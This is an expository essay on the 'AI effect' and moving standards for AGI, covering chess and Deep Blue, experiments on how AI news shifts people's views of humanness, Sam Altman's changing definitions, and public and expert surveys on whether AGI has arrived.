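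Tesler thought people demote an ability to protect their pride, which would be no reason to believe the ability was unimportant. Brooks instead attributed the change to learning how a machine does something, which can be a good reason to reconsider what its performance shows. People who learned about ELIZA's keyword rules, for example, were right to be less impressed. But all these writers were close to the field and were describing how other people received its successes. Their examples show that the AI effect happens, but they don't establish how often.

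### Chess before and after Deep Blue

Chess is the fullest example. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, said that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, but it took forty.

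Their view of chess made sense at the time. Shannon had estimated about 10¹²⁰ possible games, far too many for any machine to examine, so a strong program seemed to need to pick out a few promising moves, as people do. Newell and Simon also wanted their programs to explain human thought. In *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck recalls Simon's remark that Newell's programs "exhibited the very intelligence they explained".

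In 1979, Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

Deep Blue proved Hofstadter wrong when it beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and could not talk about poetry or any other subject. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in February 1996, after the machine won one game of an earlier match that Kasparov won overall. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought, but now realised that a player could bypass deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

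Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, made the same comparison in the same newspaper a year later but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. The two men agreed about what the machine did, but McDermott thought that playing so well was a kind of thinking, while Hofstadter reserved the word for something closer to what people do.

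IBM itself said on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Richard Korf, a computer scientist at UCLA, argued in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (1997) that this claim was inaccurate, typical of a widespread habit in the field, and harmful to AI. Tesler's explanation doesn't fit this case well, since IBM had good reason to be proud of its machine and no obvious reason to feel threatened by it.

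Some critics had objected long before Deep Blue won. John McCarthy (1989), who coined the term "artificial intelligence", noted in a draft paper that a machine had just beaten a grandmaster for the first time, but had used millions of times as much computation as its opponent. He complained that chess programming had become more of a sport and a business than a science. *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), the summary of a conference discussion, cited psychological studies indicating that human players reason quite differently from chess programs. Such critics could call Deep Blue a poor guide to intelligence without changing their position. Hofstadter had to change his, and he admitted that he had been wrong about chess and explained why.

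### An experiment on what people value in humans

The main experimental research on the AI effect is a set of five studies that Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford published in 2023, with 5,111 participants in total. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that the work began when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, and Santoro and Monin noticed that people who discussed it often seemed defensive and talked about what AI still couldn't do.

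Researchers asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each of 20 human attributes. People saw a small gap between humans and AI on ten of them, such as logic, language and memory, and a large gap on the other ten, such as morality, humour and relationships. About 800 people then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the attributes with a large gap as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

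Santoro and Monin ran further experiments to test other explanations, such as participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In one of them, a brief statement that AI was advancing, without an article, was enough to raise the ratings.

The researchers had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that humans share with AI, which are the ones Tesler's adage is about, but the participants didn't. Those who had just read about advances in AI considered logic as essential to being human as the others did. The experiment therefore supports only half of the usual story, because people gave more weight to what machines lack without giving less to what machines can do.

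The study also measured ideas of humanness, not of intelligence or AGI. Hardly any definitions of AGI mention love or spirituality, so participants could come to value these more without becoming less willing to call a machine AGI. Participants also may not have felt threatened. Someone asked what is distinctive about Canada will probably mention different things after reading about the United States than after reading about Japan, without feeling threatened by either country.

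Santoro and Monin's summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, gives the direction of the shift but not its size. The size matters because large samples can reveal differences too small to affect anyone's verdict on a product. They say they collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened by advances in AI.

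No independent team seems to have published a replication. In related experiments reported in *AI-induced dehumanization*, people attributed a humanlike mind to a machine with social and emotional abilities, and then judged real people to be less human. This effect weakened when the machine also had abilities that no human could have, and people contrasted humans with machines instead. How AI changes people's idea of humanity may therefore depend on which of its abilities they hear about.

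### Four changes that look alike

None of these experiments can show whether a particular critic or executive has moved a standard unfairly. That requires comparing what the person said before and after a system's results. The table separates four changes that people call moving the goalposts.

| Change | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the bar without a new reason | A critic demands a good novel, gets one, and demands a masterpiece | Is there any new fact except that a machine passed? Could most people pass the new test? |
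| Finding that a test did not measure what people thought | Hofstadter on chess | Does the machine fail at other things that people who pass can do? |
| Stating a condition that people had assumed | An employer says that a new worker must remember yesterday's instructions | Did anyone write the condition down before the result? |
| Lowering the bar so that a product passes | A company first promises a system that can do most jobs, then settles for one that helps with them | What did the earlier wording require? Who gains from the new one? |

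A condition can be genuine even if nobody wrote it down. Examiners don't require candidates to remember who they are, because every candidate does, so the requirement is worth stating only when a machine lacks the ability. An old document isn't always good evidence that a condition is genuine. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a survey two decades ago had collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, so a determined critic could find an early source for almost any condition. An early statement is more convincing if it came from the person now raising the condition, or from people on both sides of the debate.

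### Sceptics who ask for reliability and learning

Sceptics often say that a system isn't AGI if it makes unpredictable mistakes or cannot learn on the job. Neither condition is new. Gubrud's 1997 definition required a system to acquire general knowledge as well as reason with it. In 2022, months before ChatGPT, Gary Marcus defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. Bubeck's team at Microsoft listed continual learning and long-term memory among the things GPT-4 lacked.

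Gordon, the programmer who announced AGI in February 2026, acknowledged in *AGI is Here* that people often use the term for a system that has completely solved continual learning, perceives the world through all the senses and can control robots. By his own account, sceptics who asked for continual learning were following common usage, and he was proposing a lower bar, which he openly called "minimum viable AGI". He also told a commenter that his announcement might wake people up and lead them to act against existential risk, which may be a good reason to announce AGI but isn't evidence that it exists.

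A reasonable condition for AGI can still become unfair if it gets stricter each time a system comes closer to meeting it. One commenter on Gordon's post suspected that coding agents already had a weak form of continual learning, because they could update their notes and skills and work in groups. A sceptic who had asked only for a system that remembers yesterday's work might have to accept that an agent with good notes meets that condition. If the sceptic then insists that learning must change the model itself, they should explain why, for instance by naming something that people can learn and the note-taking agent can't.

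Another commenter argued that a system is narrow if a typical human can do even one task on a computer that the system can't. Few humans would pass this test, since nearly everyone is worse than typical at something.

Marcus's own tests have become harder in at least one respect. The five he proposed in 2022 included following the plot of a film, and none required prizewinning work. His later list with Miles Brundage included writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Language models became much better writers between the two lists, but that does not justify demanding a rarer talent. He and Brundage wrote the later list for a bet on the progress of AI, and hard tasks suit that purpose. The list raises the standard for AGI only when somebody uses it to decide whether a system is AGI. François Chollet is easier to defend, because he warned before any model did well on his ARC-AGI test that passing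 it would not prove AGI.

### Sam Altman's statements, 2023 to 2025

Since OpenAI's Charter defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, Sam Altman has described it in several other ways.

| Date | What Altman said |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | AGI means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans |
| September 2023 | AGI is the equivalent of a median human whom one could hire as a co-worker |
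| December 2024 | AGI will matter much less than people expect |
| February 2025 | The term is weakly defined, but generally means a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields |
| August 2025 | AGI is not a very useful term, and GPT-5 does not learn continuously, which should be part of AGI |
| December 2025 | "We never defined that", and AGI "kinda went whooshing by" |

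The standard did not fall steadily. Matching a median co-worker is a lower standard than being generally smarter than humans, but in August 2025 Altman added the same condition about learning that many sceptics had. His opinion of the term also varied. Earlier that year, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said he started the company because he believed in building AGI. In October, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he seemed to treat the choice of term as unimportant, describing the company's aim as "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence".

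Altman spoke to Kantrowitz (2025) in December for *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, he proposed that people agree AGI had already arrived. "Okay, fine, we built AGIs," he said, and suggested moving on to superintelligence.

"We never defined that" is hard to reconcile with the Charter. He may have meant that OpenAI never had a definition precise enough to settle the question, which is true. But in December 2025 nobody had shown that an OpenAI model could outperform humans at most economically valuable work with little supervision, and OpenAI had not released one that learned continuously. His proposal therefore looks like lowering the standard so that existing products meet it. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft doesn't explain the proposal, because a podcast remark had no effect under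 the terms then in force.

One part of the proposal is more convincing, which is Altman's claim that AGI had not changed the world much, at least so far. He had predicted this, so it sounds less like an excuse for calling an ordinary product AGI. In 2024 he forecast that AGI would arrive within five years and "whoosh by" with surprisingly little effect on society, Windows Central reports, and The Verge (2024) covered his view that it would "matter much less" than people expect. But this prediction never fitted the Charter, because a system that did most valuable work better than people would presumably change society a great deal. Altman therefore seems to have had a weaker kind of AGI in mind at least a year before he said it had gone by.

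His suggested definition of superintelligence is more specific. Such a system would do a better job than any person, even one with help from AI, as president of the United States, head of a major company or scientist in charge of a very large laboratory. This definition specifies the jobs and the comparison group, which the Charter does not do for AGI. However, a fair test for the presidency would be difficult to arrange.

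People can also reject the term "AGI" without lowering any standard. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it imprecise in October 2024 and wrote about "powerful AI" instead. His description of powerful AI included being smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, which is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that focusing on such a contested idea makes it harder to choose effective goals. That objection doesn't depend on how well the latest model performs, unlike that of an executive who calls the term meaningless when a product falls short and uses it again when the next one does well.

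### When companies build machines to pass the test

The best reply to the charge of bad faith is that a test can become less reliable. People choose a test when no machine can pass it, so they know only what passing shows about humans. Engineers who then try to build a machine that passes may find a way for it to do so without the ability the test was meant to detect.

McCarthy compared computer chess to genetics, where researchers study fruit flies because much of what they learn also applies to other animals. In a passage that HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* (2010) quotes, he said computer chess had developed as if geneticists after 1910 had organised fruit fly races and concentrated on breeding flies that could win them. Those geneticists would have bred very fast flies but learned much less about heredity.

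An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system has general intelligence, and that a generally intelligent system would pass a certain test 90% of the time. If nobody has prepared a system for the test, one without general intelligence passes only 1% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that the system is generally intelligent to

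0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91, or 91%.

Now suppose that companies have spent years training systems for the test, so that even those without general intelligence pass 60% of the time. The same calculation gives

0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14, or 14%.

The sceptic can sincerely say, before any system is ready for the test, that a pass would convince them, and still be sincerely unconvinced when a system passes years later. Their idea of general intelligence is the same in both cases, and so is the result they are judging.

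The objection that a system was built or trained for the test it passed is strong for Deep Blue, because IBM designed its chips specifically for chess. It is much weaker for the unicorn that GPT-4 drew for Bubeck, because probably nobody trained GPT-4 to draw unicorns. Most exams and benchmarks that language models pass fall between these cases, and outsiders usually can't tell how much a model was trained for them. Sceptics who raise this objection should therefore look for evidence, such as a much lower score on new questions of the same kind.

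Somebody could also use this reply as an excuse to dismiss every test as soon as a machine passes it, because it is always plausible that engineers had aimed at the test. Proposing a harder test of the same kind doesn't help for long. After Deep Blue's victory, "Chess Isn't Tough Enough", a paper in AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), looked for better games for contests between minds and machines. McCarthy thought Go programs were weak because Go requires players to divide a position into parts, and nobody knew how to make computers do this effectively. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, but it could only play Go.

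A sceptic can guard against shifting standards by saying in advance which result would change their mind, and by choosing one that engineers would find hard to target. For example, they could ask for success on a random sample of real jobs kept secret until the day of the test. If a system succeeded and the sceptic still refused to count it without identifying a fault in how the test was run, they would find a charge of bad faith much harder to answer.

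## Surveys of the public, users and experts

The critics and executives who argue about AGI in public may be unusual in how often they change their standards, or in having standards at all. To learn how common a view is, researchers have to ask people who did not volunteer one. Several surveys have done this, but they mostly asked the general public or AI researchers, not early adopters, and their questions differ so much that the results are hard to compare.

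### Who thought AGI had arrived in 2023

In March 2023 the polling company Public First asked 2,052 American adults when they expected a human-level AGI. The summary of *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) reports that 28% believed it had already happened, but the body of the report gives 21%. The median forecast is 2023–2029 in the summary and 2030–2039 in the body.

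Public First ran a similar poll of 2,003 British adults that month, and its British report contains the same sentence, with the same 21% and median of 2030–2039. Somebody probably copied the British text into the American report without changing the numbers. If so, 28% is the right figure for the United States.

If so, Americans were 7 percentage points more likely than Britons to think that AGI existed. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large between samples of about 2,000. But the British poll ended on 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, while the American poll continued for another five days. News of the release could explain some of the difference.

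The poll also asked Americans what an AI would have to do to be as smart as a human. The most popular answer was holding a conversation with a person (47%), followed by being creative (43%) and discovering a new scientific idea (40%). ChatGPT already met the first of these standards. Among Britons, the most popular answer was feeling emotions, which hardly any researcher's definition of AGI requires.

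Some people who said that AGI had arrived seem not to have thought it could do everything a human can. Only 15% of Americans thought AI could provide therapy or counselling at a human level. Even if all of them believed AGI had arrived, at least another 13% of the sample believed it too while doubting that AI could do this job at a human level. Their definition of AGI may allow for gaps, like Ben's rule or Anna's, or they may not have noticed any tension between their answers.

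Many of these judgements about AGI came from people who knew little about what AI could already do. Only a third of respondents had used ChatGPT, and just 54% thought AI could play chess at a human level, 26 years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The true share may be somewhat higher, because people who pick abilities from a long list tend to miss some that they would accept if asked about them separately.

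The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July of the same year as a supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. New Scientist later reported that about 30% of respondents thought AGI already existed, close to Public First's 28%. The magazine defined AGI for its readers, but Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) say in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* that they deliberately gave respondents no definition, to learn how people react to the term itself.

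The survey did define "robots/AIs", as "intelligent entities built by humans", and gave computer programs that solve problems as one example. It showed this definition at the start and again on relevant pages. Someone who had just read that ordinary problem-solving programs are intelligent entities might reasonably conclude that an "artificial general intelligence" already existed. It is therefore unclear how many of the 30% were thinking of anything a researcher would call AGI.

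### What a median of two years means

The AIMS supplement asked people to guess how many years it would take for somebody to create the first AGI. They could enter a number or say that it already existed or would never happen. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), a paper on the AIMS surveys, reports a median of two years, excluding those who answered "never". The medians for human-level AI and for superintelligence were both five years.

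The median includes people who thought AGI already existed, whose answers counted as zero years, so it doesn't show that a typical American expected AGI in 2025. Suppose that out of 100 people, 30 say AGI exists, 60 name a future date and 10 say never (the 10 is an assumption). Without the 10, the median is at about the 45th of the remaining 90 answers. The first 30 are zero, so the median is the 15th of the 60 future dates. Three quarters of the people who still expected AGI would then have given an answer of two years or more.

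The median forecast for a milestone can be shorter when it includes people who think the milestone has already been reached. One example is AI sentience, meaning the capacity for experiences such as happiness and suffering. In the main AIMS survey of 2023, the median time until AI becomes sentient was five years with those people included and ten years among people who expected it in the future.

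People also expected AGI three years before human-level AI, which is strange because most researchers define AGI as roughly human-level or better. The same people answered both questions, so the gap can't come from a difference between samples. Many respondents must have thought that AGI was less capable than human-level AI, perhaps because "general" suggests something ordinary. They also gave the same median for human-level AI and superintelligence, though superintelligence is by definition far more capable. Either they expected very rapid progress from one to the other, or the two terms seemed alike to them.

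The Sentience Institute points out that forecasts on Metaculus put the milestones in a different order, with human-machine parity first, then AGI, then superintelligence. The Metaculus questions had detailed criteria, and those for parity happened to be fairly easy to meet. The expected order therefore depends heavily on what people have read about the milestones, and the AIMS respondents had read nothing about them.

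### How wording changes the answer

No survey seems to have randomly assigned people different definitions of AGI and then asked them whether it exists. The closest evidence comes from the AIMS questions about sentience, which asked about the same belief in more than one way.

When people could answer yes, no or not sure, 18.8% said that some current AI was sentient and 39.0% were not sure. When they had to give a number of years, with "already" and "never" as the alternatives, 20.0% chose "already". The share who believed in sentient AI was therefore similar in both formats, but the share who ruled it out was different. When asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 23.8% said no and 38.0% were not sure, while only 10.0% chose "never" in the question about years.

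That question had no option for people who were unsure, so many of them presumably entered a number. Some people who would have said that AI can never be sentient must have entered one too. The AGI question used the same format, so some of the answers behind its median of two years may come from people who didn't really expect AGI to arrive.

The question format also affected whether Americans seemed to have changed their minds about machine sentience between 2021 and 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release. The shares who answered "already" and "never" to the question about years both changed significantly, but answers to the yes-or-no question did not.

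People also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown in a survey. In the AIMS supplement, 71.0% of those with an opinion agreed that they supported government regulation to slow down AI, but 36.7% agreed that they *opposed* it. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people almost certainly agreed with both. More people would probably say that "AGI has been achieved" if they were asked whether they agree with that statement than if they had to choose between it and its opposite.

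Surveys can get different results even when they word a question identically. The AIMS supplement repeated a question from an April 2023 YouGov poll about how likely AI was to eventually become more intelligent than people. In the AIMS sample, 69.8% thought this likely, compared with 57% in YouGov's. The AIMS figure includes people who said AI was already more intelligent, whom YouGov may have counted separately. The two surveys also recruited people differently, and the AIMS respondents saw many other questions about AI. Given these differences, the whole 13-point gap shouldn't be attributed to a change of opinion over a few weeks.

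### Smarter than whom?

More than three years later, YouGov asked a question that did not use the term AGI. From 16 to 20 July 2026, it asked 1,110 adult US citizens whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. Of these, 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. So 58% thought that AI could think at least as well as the average person, about six weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

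The question didn't mention the range of tasks, so these 58% might well have denied that AI was AGI. When YouGov asked about particular kinds of question, people seemed to describe AI as better at some than at others.

| Type of question | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

The answers about complex reasoning are almost the same as those about thinking in general, so people may have taken "thinking" to mean mainly complex reasoning. If they had taken it to mean knowing facts or inventing things, the overall result might have been quite different.

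YouGov also varied the group that AI was compared with. The share who said AI thinks better exceeded the share who said it thinks worse by 45 points for toddlers, 27 for high school students and 4 for the average person, a decline one would expect. But the gap was still 1 point in AI's favour for college professors and 2 for computer programmers. The gaps for the last three groups differ by less than the poll's margin of error of about 4 points, so people apparently drew little distinction between an average person and a professor when they compared them with AI.

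AI led the average person by 4 points, but it led Democrats by 13 and Republicans by 15. Supporters of each party were much more likely to say that AI was smarter than the other party than that it was smarter than their own. Similarly, 52% said that AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 51% that it thinks better than Joe Biden. Many of these people were surely expressing an opinion of the politician. Answers to a question that compares AI with people depend on what respondents think of both, and people's opinions of lawyers or of their own colleagues could have a similar but milder effect.

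### Users and non-users

Early adopters use AI more than most people, and heavy users may be readier to call it generally intelligent. YouGov found that Americans who use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to say that AI is better than humans at all three kinds of question in the table. Its article doesn't give separate percentages for the two groups, so the size of the difference is unclear.

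Elon University in North Carolina surveyed 500 American users of language models in January 2025, and 49% said that the models were smarter than they were. The survey didn't include non-users, who might have answered differently. Respondents also compared the models only with themselves. A user might think that a chatbot is smarter than they are because it knows more chemistry, without thinking that it matches the abilities of people in general.

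These surveys don't establish that using AI convinces people of its intelligence, because the results would look the same if use changed nobody's opinion. Use may still have this effect, since the experiments described earlier suggest that people can generalise too far from a few good answers.

Suppose that 200 people try a chatbot, and that half of them are impressed on the first day and half aren't. Of the impressed, 80 become heavy users. Of the others, only 20 do. A survey a year later finds that 80% of heavy users are impressed with AI, compared with 20% of those who hardly use it. Everyone still has the opinion they formed on the first day, and the difference comes entirely from who kept using the product. (The numbers are invented, but disappointed customers do tend to leave.)

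Other factors, such as political affiliation, could also make people both use AI and think well of it. In YouGov's poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI, to expect good effects from it and to rate it above most of the public figures on the list. Comparing users with non-users therefore partly means comparing Republicans with Democrats. Age and occupation could produce similar differences. Pollsters can adjust only for characteristics they have recorded, which leaves out unrecorded ones such as a general enthusiasm for gadgets.

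In the AIMS supplement, the strongest predictor of how much mind people attributed to language models was how often they read or watched material about AI. After adjustment for differences such as age, gender and politics, people whose exposure was one standard deviation higher gave ratings about a third of a standard deviation higher. The ratings covered 14 capacities, from thinking analytically to having feelings, so they did not measure belief in AGI.

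The material about AI included films, comics and news as well as research papers, so someone could score highly without ever having used a chatbot. But people who read and watched a lot about AI also tended to interact with it often, with a correlation of about 0.57. Because the two were so closely related, the researchers put only one of them in their statistical model. They could not tell how much of the association came from using AI and how much from hearing about it. People who already found machine minds plausible may also have been more likely to do either.

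An experiment could separate these explanations. A researcher could give a subscription to a random half of a group of non-users, ask the whole group the same questions some months later and compare the two halves. Because of the random assignment, the halves should be about equally enthusiastic and have similar politics. The researcher would have to include people who had stopped using the subscription, or satisfied customers would again be over-represented.

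### Why AI researchers gave both 2047 and 2116

The best-known surveys of AI researchers collect forecasts and avoid the term AGI. In 2023 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defined as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

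Half of the participants named the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each of 1,714 responses and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047.

The 2047 date comes from averaging researchers' forecasts, so a typical researcher didn't necessarily expect such machines in that year. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, although neither thinks the chances are even. The average can hide the kind of disagreement that makes AGI contentious.

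*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) also reports forecasts of when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The average curve did not reach 50% until 2116, 69 years later than for all tasks. This gap is hard to justify because an occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too.

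Grace and colleagues did not know what caused the gap, but they noted that the questions differed in more than the definition. Only the first included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People answered the second after forecasting the automation of several specific occupations. Thinking about a surgeon's work may remind someone of difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. If so, the later date might be the more carefully considered one, though it could also be too late if people concentrated on obstacles and forgot how quickly AI had been improving.

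The wording of the question seems to have affected forecasts more than a year of news did. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and ChatGPT was released between the two. The gap between the answers to the two differently worded questions in 2023 was more than five times as large. The 2023 survey also invited researchers from more conferences, so the 13-year shift can't all be attributed to people changing their minds.

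### Experts on what experts will say

AI Impacts at least described an event that researchers could try to recognise. Other surveys ask who will say that AGI exists, which avoids having to define it.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, was to affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions, gave a 1% chance. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The question has a clear answer if Bostrom is willing to give one, but that answer depends on his standards alone.

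The institute later replaced the single judge with a panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey in which AGI counts as having arrived when most of the institute's expert panel agree that it exists. To qualify, a system has to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it would, the median expert expected agreement in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

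That assumption is easy to lose in a headline. If the chance of agreement by 2100 is 80%, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance of agreement by 2050 is only about

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

(This is approximate, because it combines medians from two questions.) A 50% chance without the assumption would come some years after 2050.

The question measures when respondents expect the panel to agree that AGI exists, which may differ from when they expect AI to have the required abilities. A panel member who believes that AGI already exists could consistently answer 2050 because they expect their colleagues to take that long to agree. Another could think that machines will meet the definition in 2040 but answer 2045 because they expect the panel to spend five years debating borderline occupations, such as plumbing supervisor. The answer also depends on who is on the panel. Under this rule,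 AGI could arrive simply because a few sceptics retired and the share of members who agree rose from 49% to 51%.

In the autumn of 2023, Elon University asked experts and analysts whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *thoughts on artificial general intelligence* reports that, of the 231 who answered the AGI questions, 45% said this was likely, 49% said it was unlikely and 6% didn't know. The center presents this as a nearly even split, but respondents may not have been split over AGI itself. Someone certain that AGI would exist by 2040 could still answer "unlikely", because a consensus is harder to reach than a majority and scientists rarely reach one about anything so poorly defined.

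The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report published in March 2025. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only one route to AGI, so the result does not show that most experts think AGI is far away, though people often cite it as evidence of this. A researcher who expected a new method to work within two years could have given the same answer. It is also unclear whether the systems of 2026 count as scaled-up versions of early 2025 approaches, since companies changed how they train models as well as making them larger.

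### The results side by side

The table lists the main results, with the most obvious reason for caution about each.

| Respondents and date | Question | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,052 US adults, March 2023 | When will human-level AGI arrive? | 28% said it already had | 21% in another part of the report |
| 2,003 UK adults, March 2023 | Similar question | 21% said it already had | Ended on the day of GPT-4's release |
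| 1,099 US adults, May–July 2023 | How many years until the first AGI? | Median of 2; about 30% said it existed | No definition |
| AI researchers, 2023 | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply? | 50% chance by 2047 | Average of very different forecasts |
| AI researchers, 2023 | When will all occupations be fully automatable? | 50% chance by 2116 | Followed questions about specific jobs |
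| 231 experts and analysts, autumn 2023 | Will there be consensus by 2040 that AGI has been achieved? | 45% likely, 49% unlikely | About consensus, not abilities |
| 500 US users of language models, January 2025 | Is the model smarter than you? | 49% said yes | No non-users |
| 475 AAAI respondents, published March 2025 | Will scaling current approaches produce AGI? | 76% said unlikely | About one method |
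| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | When will most of the panel agree that AGI exists? | Median of 2050 | Assumes agreement before 2100 |
| 1,110 US adult citizens, July 2026 | Does AI think better than the average person? | 33% better, 25% the same, 29% worse | Doesn't mention AGI or range |

The public's estimate of two years and the researchers' estimate of 2047, both from 2023, are answers to different questions. The public was asked about a term that nobody had explained to them, while the researchers were asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The Sentience Institute compared the two estimates, with a warning about definitions, and concluded that the public expected advanced AI sooner than experts did. That may well be true, but we can't tell from these estimates how much sooner. Many researchers would probably have given an earlier date for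 something that could merely hold a good conversation.

The public's five-year figure for human-level AI is a slightly fairer comparison. The gap is still almost two decades, but the AIMS researchers did not define "human-level AI" either, and matching people is easier than outdoing them at everything.

In 2023, 28% of Americans surveyed said that a human-level AGI existed, and in 2026, 33% said that AI thinks *better* than an average person. Because the questions differed, these figures don't reliably measure a change in belief in AGI. The apparent change also depends on which 2026 answers one counts. Counting only "better" makes belief seem to have grown a little, while including "about the same" brings the 2026 figure to 58% and makes belief seem to have doubled.

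The researchers' 2023 forecast and the superforecasters' 2026 forecast both give the year 2047, but this is a coincidence. The researchers' date is the year in which an average probability of machines outperforming people reached 50%. The superforecasters' date is an estimate of when a panel will agree about AGI, assuming it eventually does. The matching dates don't show that expert opinion stayed the same for three years while AI improved.

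Comparisons are safer between Public First's American and British polls, which the company ran in the same month and reported in nearly the same words, and between the AIMS medians for AGI and human-level AI, which came from the same respondents. Two organisations, using separate samples, found that more than a quarter of Americans were willing to say in the spring of 2023 that AGI existed, so that conclusion is also fairly safe. The belief was therefore already common among the public when Microsoft's researchers were attracting criticism for seeing even "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. But the researchers and the public can't have been using the same standard, and most of the public had never tried ChatGPT, let alone GPT-4.

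### Following the same people

The surveys of the public and of users questioned each person only once. AIMS has run more than once since 2021, each time with a new sample, so *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* can show how American opinion changed but not which individuals changed their minds. No survey seems to have asked early adopters soon after a system's release whether it was AGI, then asked the same people again months later.

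Surveys that use a new sample each time can miss a great deal of change. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 early users call a system AGI in its first week. Over the next three months, 150 of them become disillusioned and 150 of the others are won over by better results. A second survey would find 30% again, so opinion would seem stable even though 300 people had changed their minds. (These numbers are invented too.) If the researchers had surveyed the same people both times and recorded each person's answers, they could have seen both changes and asked people for their reasons.

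Such a study would be cheap by the standards of AI research, but it would have to begin within days of a release, before people knew how the argument would turn out. It would also have to follow people who lost interest in the product, since they may be the most likely to have changed their minds. Models last only a few months, so many participants would have moved to a newer one by the second interview and might find it hard to say whether they were still judging the old one.
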